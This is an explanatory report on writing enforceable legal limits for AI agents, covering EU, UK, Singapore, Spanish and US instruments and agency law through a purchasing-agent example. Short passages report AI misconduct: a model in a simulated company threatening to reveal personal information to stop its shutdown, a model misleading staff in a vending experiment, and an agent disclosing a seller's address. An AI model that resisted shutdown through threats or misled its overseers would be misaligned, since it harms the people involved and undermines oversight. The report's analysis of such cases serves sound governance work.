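# Writing legally enforceable limits for AI agent deployments

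## What does it mean to bound an AI agent, and when is a bound enforceable?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Unlike a chatbot, which writes a reply and waits, an agent can search a supplier's catalogue, compare prices, place an order and check a week later whether the parts arrived. To bound an agent is to restrict what it may do, for how long, with what resources and with how much supervision. Bounds can be technical, such as a payment card that declines charges above a set sum, or legal, such as a duty to use that kind of card and a penalty for failing to. A legal bound has to describe the limit in words that an inspector can check. This is difficult because people often worry most about how far an agent would go in pursuit of its goal, and nobody has a way to measure that.

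The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not define "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The Act regulates "AI systems", a category broad enough to include agents. Nannini and colleagues identify five features that distinguish agents: they plan, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without asking each time, change things outside themselves, and adjust the plan based on results. The combination of acting without asking and changing things outside the system is troublesome for lawmakers, because an agent may have transferred money before anyone checks.

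*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with a small, real case. Anthropic told its AI model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

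### The purchasing agent and the people behind it

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to keep spare parts in stock for its machines. The agent may spend up to $50,000 a month for 90 days with suppliers on an approved list. Its stock target is 30 days' supply of each part on a parts list. It can read the stock records, ask for quotes, place orders and pay for them.

Up to four parties are involved in an agent like this. The model provider develops the underlying AI model and makes it available. The agent platform runs the agent and connects it to tools, credentials or payments. The deployer, here the manufacturer, uses the agent for its own purposes. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. The manufacturer is both deployer and principal, but if it hired a procurement firm to run the agent on its behalf, the firm would be the deployer and the manufacturer would remain the principal.

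The AI Act instead distinguishes providers from deployers. Under its definitions, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An agent platform will often be the provider of the system, while a separate company provides the model.

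One firm can be both the provider and the deployer of an agent. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a deployer that takes an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), wraps it in its own software loop and connects it to a live database. The paper concludes that the line between provider and deployer "collapses" in this case. That seems too strong, because the roles can stay distinct even when one firm holds both. A manufacturer that built its own purchasing agent this way could hold both roles. The practical problem is that it may then owe a provider's duties without knowing what a provider normally knows about the model.

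The agent itself is not on the list, and under present law it should not be. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Restatement qualifies this with "at present", and some scholars disagree with it. But a court currently cannot fine an AI purchasing agent, so every legal limit on an agent has to be a duty that some person or organisation owes.

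### Five things a rule could limit

Applied to the manufacturer, the limits look like this:

- Task scope, the set of actions, systems and counterparties that the task permits: the agent may order listed parts from approved suppliers and nothing else.
- Time: the agent's authority ends after 90 days unless a person renews it.
- Resource budget, a ceiling on money, computing, tool calls or running time: the agent may spend no more than $50,000 a month.
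- Autonomy level, which states what the agent may do without human approval: the agent may reorder a familiar part alone, but a human buyer approves the first order of any new one.
- Stopping conditions: the agent stops ordering a part when stock reaches the target, and stops altogether if the manufacturer withdraws its authority.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a written delegation policy for each agent. The policy would sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. It would also set a maximum number of attempts, deadlines and other conditions for handing back control. The proposal rests on two worked examples and the advice of two practitioners, so it shows that a team can specify these limits, but not whether the limits hold in use.

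*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) presents a method for turning an organisation's obligations into technical controls, including action limits and resource budgets. It recommends that systems outside the agent should enforce the important prohibitions where feasible. An instruction in the agent's prompt to spend no more than $50,000 works only if the agent reads and follows it, but a payment system can block orders that would exceed that total even if the agent ignores the instruction.

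### Ambition

All five limits act on what the agent does, whereas ambition is a property of the agent itself. Ambition is how far the agent would go in pursuing its goal, including how much more it would seek once the goal is adequately met. A maximising agent always prefers a better score on its goal, however small the gain, while a satisficing agent accepts any outcome above a set threshold and seeks no more.

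When there is 30 days' supply of every part on the shelf, the satisficing agent does nothing until stock falls. An agent that maximises the chance of never running out prefers 31 days' supply to 30, and 60 to 31. It would prefer two warehouses to one, and might rank an exclusive contract that leaves rival buyers short even higher. Much of this could be lawful, and some of it would cost no more than $50,000 a month.

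Kolt discusses a well-known test instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It includes a target, a budget and a rough deadline, which is more than many real instructions include. But it doesn't specify which methods are acceptable or whether the agent should stop at $1 million. Arora and colleagues treat this as a design decision. They think failing to specify when an agent should stop trying is a common source of runaway behaviour, but they don't say how many cases there have been.

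The best reason for regulators to bound AI agents, even though the law already forbids fraud, theft and price-fixing, is that nobody can list every harmful route to a goal in advance, and an agent that pursues its goal hard enough will search the unlisted ones. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, placed in a simulated company with a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, learned from emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is already illegal. A spending cap or a 90-day term would not have stopped the threat either, because it required no money and little time.

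There are also arguments against regulating an agent's ambition. The vending machine lost money because Claude was gullible and bad at pricing, not because it sought too much profit. Limiting its ambition would not have fixed this, though a minimum price would have helped. Companies also have no legal duty to stop pursuing profit once they have enough, and it is hard to see why the state should object if a manufacturer's agent fills the manufacturer's own shelves with bearings. The case for regulating ambition is strongest where the excess harms outsiders, such as suppliers, rival buyers, and the owners of systems that the agent enters along the way.

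Even then the regulator needs something to measure. This is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property the rule is meant to control. Gardhouse and colleagues find that Article 15 of the AI Act already uses proxies, since it approaches the performance of high-risk systems through accuracy, robustness and consistency. Accuracy works for an image classifier, because a tester can compare its answers with a labelled set of pictures, but it works badly for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, because no single allocation is correct. A spending cap may likewise be only a loose proxy for an agent's ambition.

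### From "appropriately limited" to a clause that an inspector can use

An enforceable requirement must name who has to comply, set a condition that someone can check, and specify what evidence that party must keep, which authority can act and what the sanction is. The sentence "Organisations should keep AI agents appropriately limited" does none of this. "Organisations" could mean the model provider, the platform or the manufacturer, and an inspector could not check whether an agent is "appropriately" limited. The sentence also specifies no records, authority or penalty.

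Here is an invented replacement that covers spending alone:

> 1. Before deploying a purchasing agent, the deployer shall record in a mandate the largest sum the agent may commit in any 30 consecutive days.
> 2. The deployer shall operate a payment control, which the agent cannot alter, that rejects any order above the remaining sum.
> 3. The deployer shall keep for two years a record of every order the agent attempts or places, with the time, amount, supplier and version of the mandate.
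> 4. The market surveillance authority may inspect these records, order the deployer to suspend the agent, and fine a deployer that breaches paragraphs 1 to 3.

A mandate is a record of what an agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. For the manufacturer, the cap in paragraph 1 is $50,000 in "any 30 consecutive days". The mandate uses that wording because "a month" is ambiguous. A 90-day term starting on 15 January falls across four calendar months, so a calendar-month cap would allow $200,000 over the term, while the rolling cap allows $150,000.

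Under ETSI's *Assessment criteria*, drafting guidance from a European standards body, each requirement must have a means of verification that gives a pass or fail verdict. The draft clause can meet this condition because an inspector can add up the orders in each 30-day window and compare the total with the mandate, then submit a test order above the limit to see whether the control rejects it.

The records in paragraph 3 follow the advice of Cuneo and colleagues, who want each consequential action linked to the principal, the agent and the authorisation in force. They also want the record to separate what the agent attempted from what the system carried out, and to keep the agent's own account of events apart from the authoritative log. The vending experiment gives some support for this last precaution, since Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude misled company staff during it.

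Paragraph 4 relies on existing law for its legal force. According to ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the new EU AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities share enforcement of the Act with the European AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. If a draft named no fine, the enforcing authority could only request compliance.

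Rewriting the clause removed the word "appropriately", which was vague but pointed at what people cared about. The new clause doesn't prevent the manufacturer from writing $5 million into the mandate, or a maximising agent from spending $49,999 in every window on parts that nobody needs.

### Rules, open-textured standards and technical standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. "No more than $50,000 in any 30 consecutive days" is a rule, and "No more than the task reasonably requires" is a standard. Lawyers call the wording of such a standard open-textured because it leaves room for judgement. Article 15 of the AI Act is largely open-textured because it requires an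 "appropriate level" of accuracy and systems that are "as resilient as possible".

Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to guess how a court will interpret them, and the court then has to interpret them. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out at little cost what it requires. One consequence for agents is that a limit shared by thousands of similar deployments is a good candidate for a rule, since it can be drafted once instead of being interpreted anew for every deployer, while a standard is better suited to an unusual deployment.

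Rules can also be both too strict and too lenient. The $50,000 cap would block a $60,000 emergency order that keeps the factory running, and would permit $40,000 of waste. These errors are not necessarily due to precision, which Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates from the question of when a law's content is decided. A rule can include a detailed exception for emergencies, and a court applying a standard can settle on a crude test. A legislator could also combine a rule with a standard, using a numerical cap that the payment system enforces and a duty to set the cap no higher than the task reasonably requires. The payment system can apply the cap in milliseconds, but a person has to judge whether it was set reasonably, usually later.

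A technical standard, by contrast, is a document in which a standards body sets out requirements for a product, process or organisation. It may contain many of what Kaplow would call rules. ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011), a drafting annex from two international standards bodies, reserves "shall" for what a user has to do to conform to the document. It tells drafters to avoid "must" so that readers do not mistake the document's requirements for statutory ones. The precaution is sensible because a technical standard can be exact throughout without legally obliging anyone to follow it.

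### How guidance acquires force

Binding law applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and public authorities or courts enforce it. Ignoring voluntary guidance carries no penalty of its own. A contract binds the parties who made it, and ordinarily one of them has to complain before it is enforced. If the agent platform's terms require the manufacturer to keep a spending cap, the platform can suspend the account when the cap is no longer in place. But a rival buyer whom the agent has forced out of the market usually has no claim under those terms.

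Guidance can move from the voluntary category into the others, most simply through procurement. iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO 17007*, a catalogue entry for guidance on writing normative documents, lists both purchasers and regulators among those who can refer to such documents to obtain reliable proof of compliance. If a customer writes a technical standard on agent spending into its supply contract with the manufacturer, the manufacturer owes the customer whatever the standard requires.

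Negligence law offers a slower route. A person suing the manufacturer has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused harm. Published guidance can help a court decide what a careful deployer would have done, but whether the deployer followed it does not settle the case. The law on agents is also unsettled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering text rather than a legal authority, says courts apply existing legal tools to agents only by analogy and with inconsistent results. It advises practitioners to assume the deployer is liable unless a contract allocates liability elsewhere. Negligence also requires an injured claimant, so a court would have no claim to decide if an agent exceeded sensible limits but hurt nobody.

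The European Union has a more formal route, the harmonised standard. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a technical standard that spells out a law's general requirements. Nannini and colleagues explain that once the Official Journal cites the finished standard, a provider that applies it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may still prove compliance another way, but then has to build the argument itself. Because the presumption depends on the citation, certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies often mention in compliance discussions, does not create one.

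This process is only beginning for AI. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes as the first of its kind. EU legislators had already postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they did so to let the standards catch up. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing such standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

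For the manufacturer, though, harmonised standards may matter less than contract and negligence law. High-risk status under the AI Act depends mainly on a system's field of use, such as recruitment, credit or critical infrastructure. Ordering spare parts for a factory will usually fall outside those fields, regardless of the agent's budget or how hard it pursues its stock target.

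## What do current laws and official guidance require of deployers?

The manufacturer that runs the purchasing agent will find plenty of official advice on limiting it, but very little law that limits it. As of December 2026, the main binding rules either apply only to certain fields, such as recruitment, or hold a deployer responsible for what its agent does without specifying which limits to set. Officials in Singapore and Spain, and a group of national cyber-security agencies, have published more specific advice, but nobody can fine a deployer merely for ignoring it.

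### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models both apply to agents. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary and leaves open whether it will develop a strategy for them.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act matter most to deployers, and they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it.

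Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities.

Neither article sets an expiry date or a spending ceiling, though the duty to follow the provider's instructions could impose either. If those instructions limited a high-risk agent to commitments of up to $10,000, a deployer that let it commit $50,000 would breach Article 26, and an inspector could prove the breach from the payment records. But the provider chooses the figure, and it has a commercial reason to set it high, although fear of liability may lead it to choose a lower one.

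Article 14 sets one numerical limit on when a deployer may act on a system's output. Before the deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match. Some police and border uses are exempt. An inspector can check this rule because it covers a single kind of decision. It is much harder to check whether someone effectively oversees an agent that takes a thousand different actions in a week.

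According to the European Commission, the postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Ordering spare parts will usually fall outside both groups, so the manufacturer can expect to have no duties under Article 26 even then. If it used the same agent to shortlist applicants for maintenance jobs, Article 26 would apply to it from December 2027.

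Some of the Act does apply to ordinary agents today. It prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and since 2 August 2026 it has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. When the purchasing agent emails a salesperson at a supplier, its provider may have to ensure the salesperson knows a machine is writing. This helps the supplier but doesn't limit what the agent orders.

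The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive when it designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk under the Act. The designation puts extra risk-management duties on the model provider but doesn't restrict how freely the manufacturer may run an agent built on that model.

### Responsibility without set limits in the United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators apply existing law to agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement on 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). Its members regulate competition (the CMA), finance (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom). A commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), quotes their view that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish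 the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators want businesses to think about how consumers give an agent permission to act, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Under CMA guidance described in Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA can fine a business that breaches consumer law up to 10% of its annual global turnover.

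In Kaplow's terms this is a standard. Its advantage over a list of limits is that the business is still liable if its agent misleads customers in a way nobody anticipated. Its drawback is that it gives the business little guidance in advance. The business knows that it must not mislead anyone, but not whether its agent's authority should last a month or a year.

A DRCF report published after the joint statement addresses the limits more directly. Lewis Silkin reports that respondents considered approval before action, confirmation before purchase, spending limits and clear "off" switches essential. The firm presents these to retailers as practical steps, but they are what respondents wanted, and a retailer would not break any rule just by ignoring them.

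Meta's launch of its personal agent, Muse, in November 2026 was an early test for the regulators. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. So the regulators could influence a very large company without new legislation. But neither the new terms nor the ICO arrangement, as reported, caps what the agent may do.

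The regulators also told ministers in writing on 16 November that they expect firms to assess later product changes against legal requirements. This could matter more than any check at launch, because an update can give an agent a new tool or remove a request for approval without changing the agent's stated purpose.

British regulators plan to issue more detailed guidance. An ICO director promises guidance on agents and data protection in spring 2027 in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). The FCA plans a framework for agents in finance that will cover identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA told a parliamentary committee in October that it was not asking for new powers over AI.

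Demand for such a framework already exists. The same article describes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. The figure covers only these firms, not the whole financial sector.

Most of this does not apply to the manufacturer, because the joint statement concerns personal agents that act for consumers, and a company that buys bearings from another company is not a consumer. The FCA may affect the manufacturer indirectly. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities they would take on. A cautious bank could respond by limiting such payments in its contract with the manufacturer, which would create an enforceable spending cap that legislation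 does not impose.

### The voluntary guidance, limit by limit

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers the five limits most fully. IMDA published it in January and revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. The framework distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to pursue its goal. An agent that can read every file in a company but must follow a fixed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy.

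Under the section on limits and permissions, organisations "should consider" limiting the tools and systems an agent can reach, its autonomy, and the area it can affect if it malfunctions. This wording is very weak as a legal text, because a manufacturer that considered a limit and decided against it would have complied fully.

Task scope gets the most attention. IMDA recommends least privilege, where an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. It also recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for it. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a buyer who may sign for only $10,000 a month cannot authorise the purchasing agent to spend $50,000. This rule is useful because an inspector can check it by comparing the buyer's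 recorded authority with the agent's.

The Spanish data protection authority's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) is a guide for organisations that process personal data. It introduces the issues and does not judge whether any particular use is lawful. Its advice on scope includes a "Rule of 2". According to A&O Shearman's summary, *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (2026), the rule is that an AI system should never combine all three of processing input that nobody controls, access to sensitive information, and autonomous action.

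The purchasing agent could easily combine them. It reads supplier emails that may contain anything, can see confidential prices and bank details, and places orders without a person's approval. To follow the rule, the manufacturer could have a buyer confirm each order, or let the agent read only quotes that suppliers enter in a form with fixed fields.

The guide covers personal data, so it applies to confidential prices only by analogy. Still, the rule shows how a regulator can restrict an agent without examining its goals. The rule mainly targets outsiders who plant instructions in what the agent reads, and it would not stop an agent whose own goal favours more stock from buying a second warehouse of bearings.

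Cyber-security agencies go further in limiting what agents should access and do. In May 2026, the US agencies CISA (2026) and the National Security Agency released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* jointly with counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An unofficial summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), reports that the agencies advise against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

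It is unclear whether the purchasing agent would qualify as low-risk. Ordering listed parts from approved suppliers seems low-risk, but paying out $50,000 a month may not be. A regulator would have to define the term before enforcing the advice. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own tools and permissions. Agents with narrow permissions might then have broad access together.

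Official guidance consistently advises limiting how long an agent's authority lasts, but doesn't specify durations. IMDA recommends that this authority should generally be "time- or session-bound", and the Spanish authority warns users against permanent authorisations. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* recounts the Spanish authority's example. Someone asked an agent to sell an object and chose "always allow", believing that the agent would still ask before accepting an offer. The agent agreed a sale and gave the buyer the seller's address, and the buyer turned up at the door. This is a single anecdote, and an unclear button may have contributed as much as the lack of an expiry date.

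A case study in the Singapore framework shows how companies make exceptions. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, a user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command, which can do far more damage, is permanent for that project or command. Tencent offsets this by asking the user again when a command looks suspicious.

Resource budgets receive much less attention. IMDA mentions rate limits to prevent excessive use of tools, and suggests letting users require approval for purchases above a sum they choose. The Spanish authority suggests that users tell an agent how much it may spend, whom it may write to and when it should stop and ask, according to OKdiario's *Protección de Datos cuenta el caso de un usuario*. But Europa Press reports that the authority considers such instructions guidance for the agent and no substitute for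 permissions and confirmations.

The best example of a budget in the Singapore framework comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the total the agent may transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The cap works well for payroll because salaries are predictable. A parts budget would need a larger margin because machines break down at irregular intervals, and that would give the agent more room to overspend. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, and the account includes no independent test.

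According to Europa Press, the Spanish motto on autonomy is that the agent prepares and the person approves. IMDA recommends human approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It lists payments as irreversible, which suggests that a buyer should approve every payment the purchasing agent makes. But its framework also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the manufacturer could cite it to defend either practice.

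Dayos, a software company in the framework's case studies, resolved this by sorting its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how realistic human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. An order for parts would be hard to put in the first group, because a supplier contract is harder to undo than a password reset.

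IMDA also recommends checking whether human approval is effective, for example by recording how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes. A very low rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without checking it, although it could also mean that the agent's proposals are good.

Stopping conditions are mostly meant for emergencies. IMDA wants organisations to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and suggests that systems refuse an action by default when the human approver can't be reached. The Spanish authority advises users to learn how to halt an agent before they need to. It also expects providers to offer features including an immediate stop and an activity history, according to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026).

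One company in the Singapore framework, Cyber Sierra, sets a numerical stopping condition. Its agent fills in security questionnaires and checks its own answers, and the system ends the attempt if an answer fails the checks three times. That limit stops an agent that is failing, but the purchasing agent may succeed and keep ordering. The framework warns that an invented stock figure could lead to excessive reordering, but it treats the excess as the result of an error. An agent that targets 60 days' supply instead of 30 would over-order even from accurate figures.

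### American standards and laws for developers

The main American work on limits for deployers is still at the standards stage. In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical standards many companies follow, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on identity and authorisation. The concept paper proposes exploring how existing access-management standards could be used to authenticate agents and define their permissions. The public comment period for the concept paper closed on 2 April.

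This work addresses task scope most directly, though the request for information also covered human supervision. None of it is binding, but Pillsbury expects it could influence procurement requirements and what supervisors ask of regulated firms, as NIST's earlier frameworks have. A shared way to identify agents would also make other limits easier to enforce. For example, a payment system can't apply a cap to a purchasing agent if it can't distinguish the agent's orders from those of the human buyer who shares its login.

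Senator Mark Warner's planned bill would instead address the confidentiality of users' information and whether large platforms may shut out other companies' agents, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), which relays a June report based on a draft. For example, the bill might protect a user who sends an outside agent to buy something on Facebook Marketplace. It would let agents operate on more platforms, but the report mentions no cap on what they may spend there.

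State laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are binding, but they apply to the companies that develop those models. California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and requires them to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers. A manufacturer that rents access to a model has no obligations under either law, because it does not train the model.

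The White House accord of 29 September 2026 places no duties on deployers. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it concerns internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A regulator could not use it to penalise a signatory that abandoned its commitments.

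### Where the instruments set numbers

The table compares the main instruments. A dash means that the instrument's main provisions, or published summaries of them, contain nothing specific about that limit.

| Instrument | Task scope | Time | Resource budget | Autonomy level | Stopping conditions | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use within the provider's instructions | – | – | Competent human oversight; two people confirm a biometric match | Overseer can interrupt; deployer suspends use if a risk appears | Law, but for high-risk systems only and not yet applicable |
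| UK joint statement and later DRCF report | Businesses consider how users give permission | – | Respondents want spending limits | Respondents want approval before action | Respondents want "off" switches | No new duties; existing law binds |
| Singapore framework | Least privilege | Time- or session-bound authority | Rate limits; approval above a sum the user chooses | Human approval at checkpoints | Means to take the agent offline | Voluntary |
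| Spanish advice | Minimum access; "Rule of 2" | No permanent authorisations | User states how much the agent may spend | Confirmation before important actions | Immediate stop | Advice; data protection law binds |
| Six-agency cyber guidance | No broad access; low-risk tasks only | – | – | – | – | Voluntary |
| NIST agent work | Defined and limited permissions | – | – | Sought views on human supervision | – | Voluntary |
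| White House accord | – | – | – | – | – | Unenforceable; addresses developers |

None of these provisions sets a maximum duration for an agent's authority, a maximum sum, a maximum number of tool calls, or a level of achievement at which the agent must stop. None sets a numerical limit on task scope either, unless one counts the Spanish rule against combining three risk factors. The closest provision to a numerical limit on autonomy is the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. The other numbers in these instruments concern matters such as how long a deployer keeps logs, how large a fine can be, or how much computing brings a developer within a law.

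There is a good reason for regulators not to choose the figures. A budget of $50,000 a month is trivial for a car plant and ruinous for a small workshop, and a regulator has no way to know which parts either of them needs. Terminal 3 and Cyber Sierra could set exact limits because each knew its own task. A legislator could rely on that knowledge by requiring every deployer to choose its own figures and record them. An invented clause might read:

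> Before deploying an AI agent, the deployer shall record in the agent's mandate: (a) the systems, actions and counterparties open to the agent; (b) the date on which its authority ends; (c) the largest sum it may commit in any 30 consecutive days, and the largest number of tool calls it may make in a day; (d) the actions that require a named person's approval; and (e) the conditions under which it must stop, including a completion criterion for each task. The deployer shall not leave an entry blank, or fill it with "unlimited", "as required" or similar words.

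A completion criterion is a checkable condition for deciding that a task is done. An inspector could test compliance with this clause by reading the mandate, which would not be possible if the clause said "should consider". The clause would not ensure that the entries are sensible, since the manufacturer could set an expiry date of 2099 for an agent that buys bearings. But a court deciding whether the manufacturer took reasonable care could use that entry as evidence and ask why the agent needed authority for 73 years.

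Paragraph 1(e) goes beyond the emergency brakes in the official guidance. The manufacturer would have to write down that 30 days' supply of a part is enough, and that the agent must then stop ordering it even if money is left in the budget.

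## Can a legal rule confine an agent to its task?

Anyone who sends a person to buy something has a milder version of the manufacturer's problem, because no instruction covers everything that may come up. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has dealt with this for centuries by working out what the sender authorised. Its way of interpreting instructions is useful for AI agents, but its penalties can't be applied to software. A rule that limits an agent to its task therefore has to rely on permissions that a computer system can check, and those permissions are only as narrow as the deployer's written description of the task.

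### How agency law limits a human buyer

Suppose the manufacturer employed a human buyer instead. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as arising when a principal shows assent to another person acting on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees to do so. The buyer then has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the manufacturer wants, based on what it has communicated to them.

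Some of this authority is express, as when the principal tells the agent to order bearings, and the rest is implied. Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. In the casebook's example, a mechanic is told to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket. Ordering new brake parts is plausibly incidental to the job, but opening a research laboratory to develop better brakes is not.

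*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example with a price limit, in which a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable lately, because that is a reasonable reading of the instruction. If the agent spends $150, they have exceeded their authority and may have to pay the extra $50 themselves. Section 8.09 of the Restatement states the underlying duty to act only within actual authority.

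Suppliers can't see a buyer's private instructions, so the law also recognises apparent authority. Under section 2.03, an agent's act binds the principal when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. If the manufacturer gives its buyer the title "head of procurement" but privately limits them to $10,000 an order, a supplier that doesn't know about the limit can usually enforce a $30,000 order, and the manufacturer would have to seek any remedy from the buyer.

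Under section 3.15, a buyer needs authority to hand work to a subagent, and stays responsible to the manufacturer for what the subagent does. The manufacturer can also ratify an unauthorised order by approving it afterwards, which gives the order the same effect as an authorised one. Ratification generally requires that the manufacturer knew the important facts when it approved.

### What transfers to software

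None of this applies directly to computer programs, which the Restatement treats as instruments of the people who use them. Its definition of agency requires the agent's consent, which software doesn't give, and software also can't owe the missing $50.

As a result, the duty in section 8.09 loses most of its force. A human buyer stays within a limit partly because they could lose money or their job for crossing it. When a purchasing agent overspends, the manufacturer bears the loss unless it can recover it from the platform or model provider.

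The phrase "reasonably understands" is also awkward, because it refers to a person's state of mind. A court could instead ask what a competent human buyer would have understood from the same mandate. This would keep the test without assuming that software understands anything. It would help to settle afterwards whether the manufacturer had authorised an order, but it wouldn't stop the agent from placing the order.

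AI agents most often need help with implied limits. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. Most human shoppers would have realised that nobody wanted to pay that much for eggs, even without a stated maximum. Riedl and Desai argue that training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at filling gaps in its instructions, but they accept that the right answer can change with circumstances. For example, a high price for eggs might be reasonable after an outbreak of bird flu.

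The rules that protect third parties transfer more easily to AI agents, because they don't depend on anything in the agent's mind. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through agents but doesn't let them escape the consequences by doing so. This reasoning applies just as well to a company that acts through software. Riedl and Desai cite an airline whose chatbot promised a lower fare than company policy allowed. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which led to much the same result as apparent authority without treating the chatbot as an agent.

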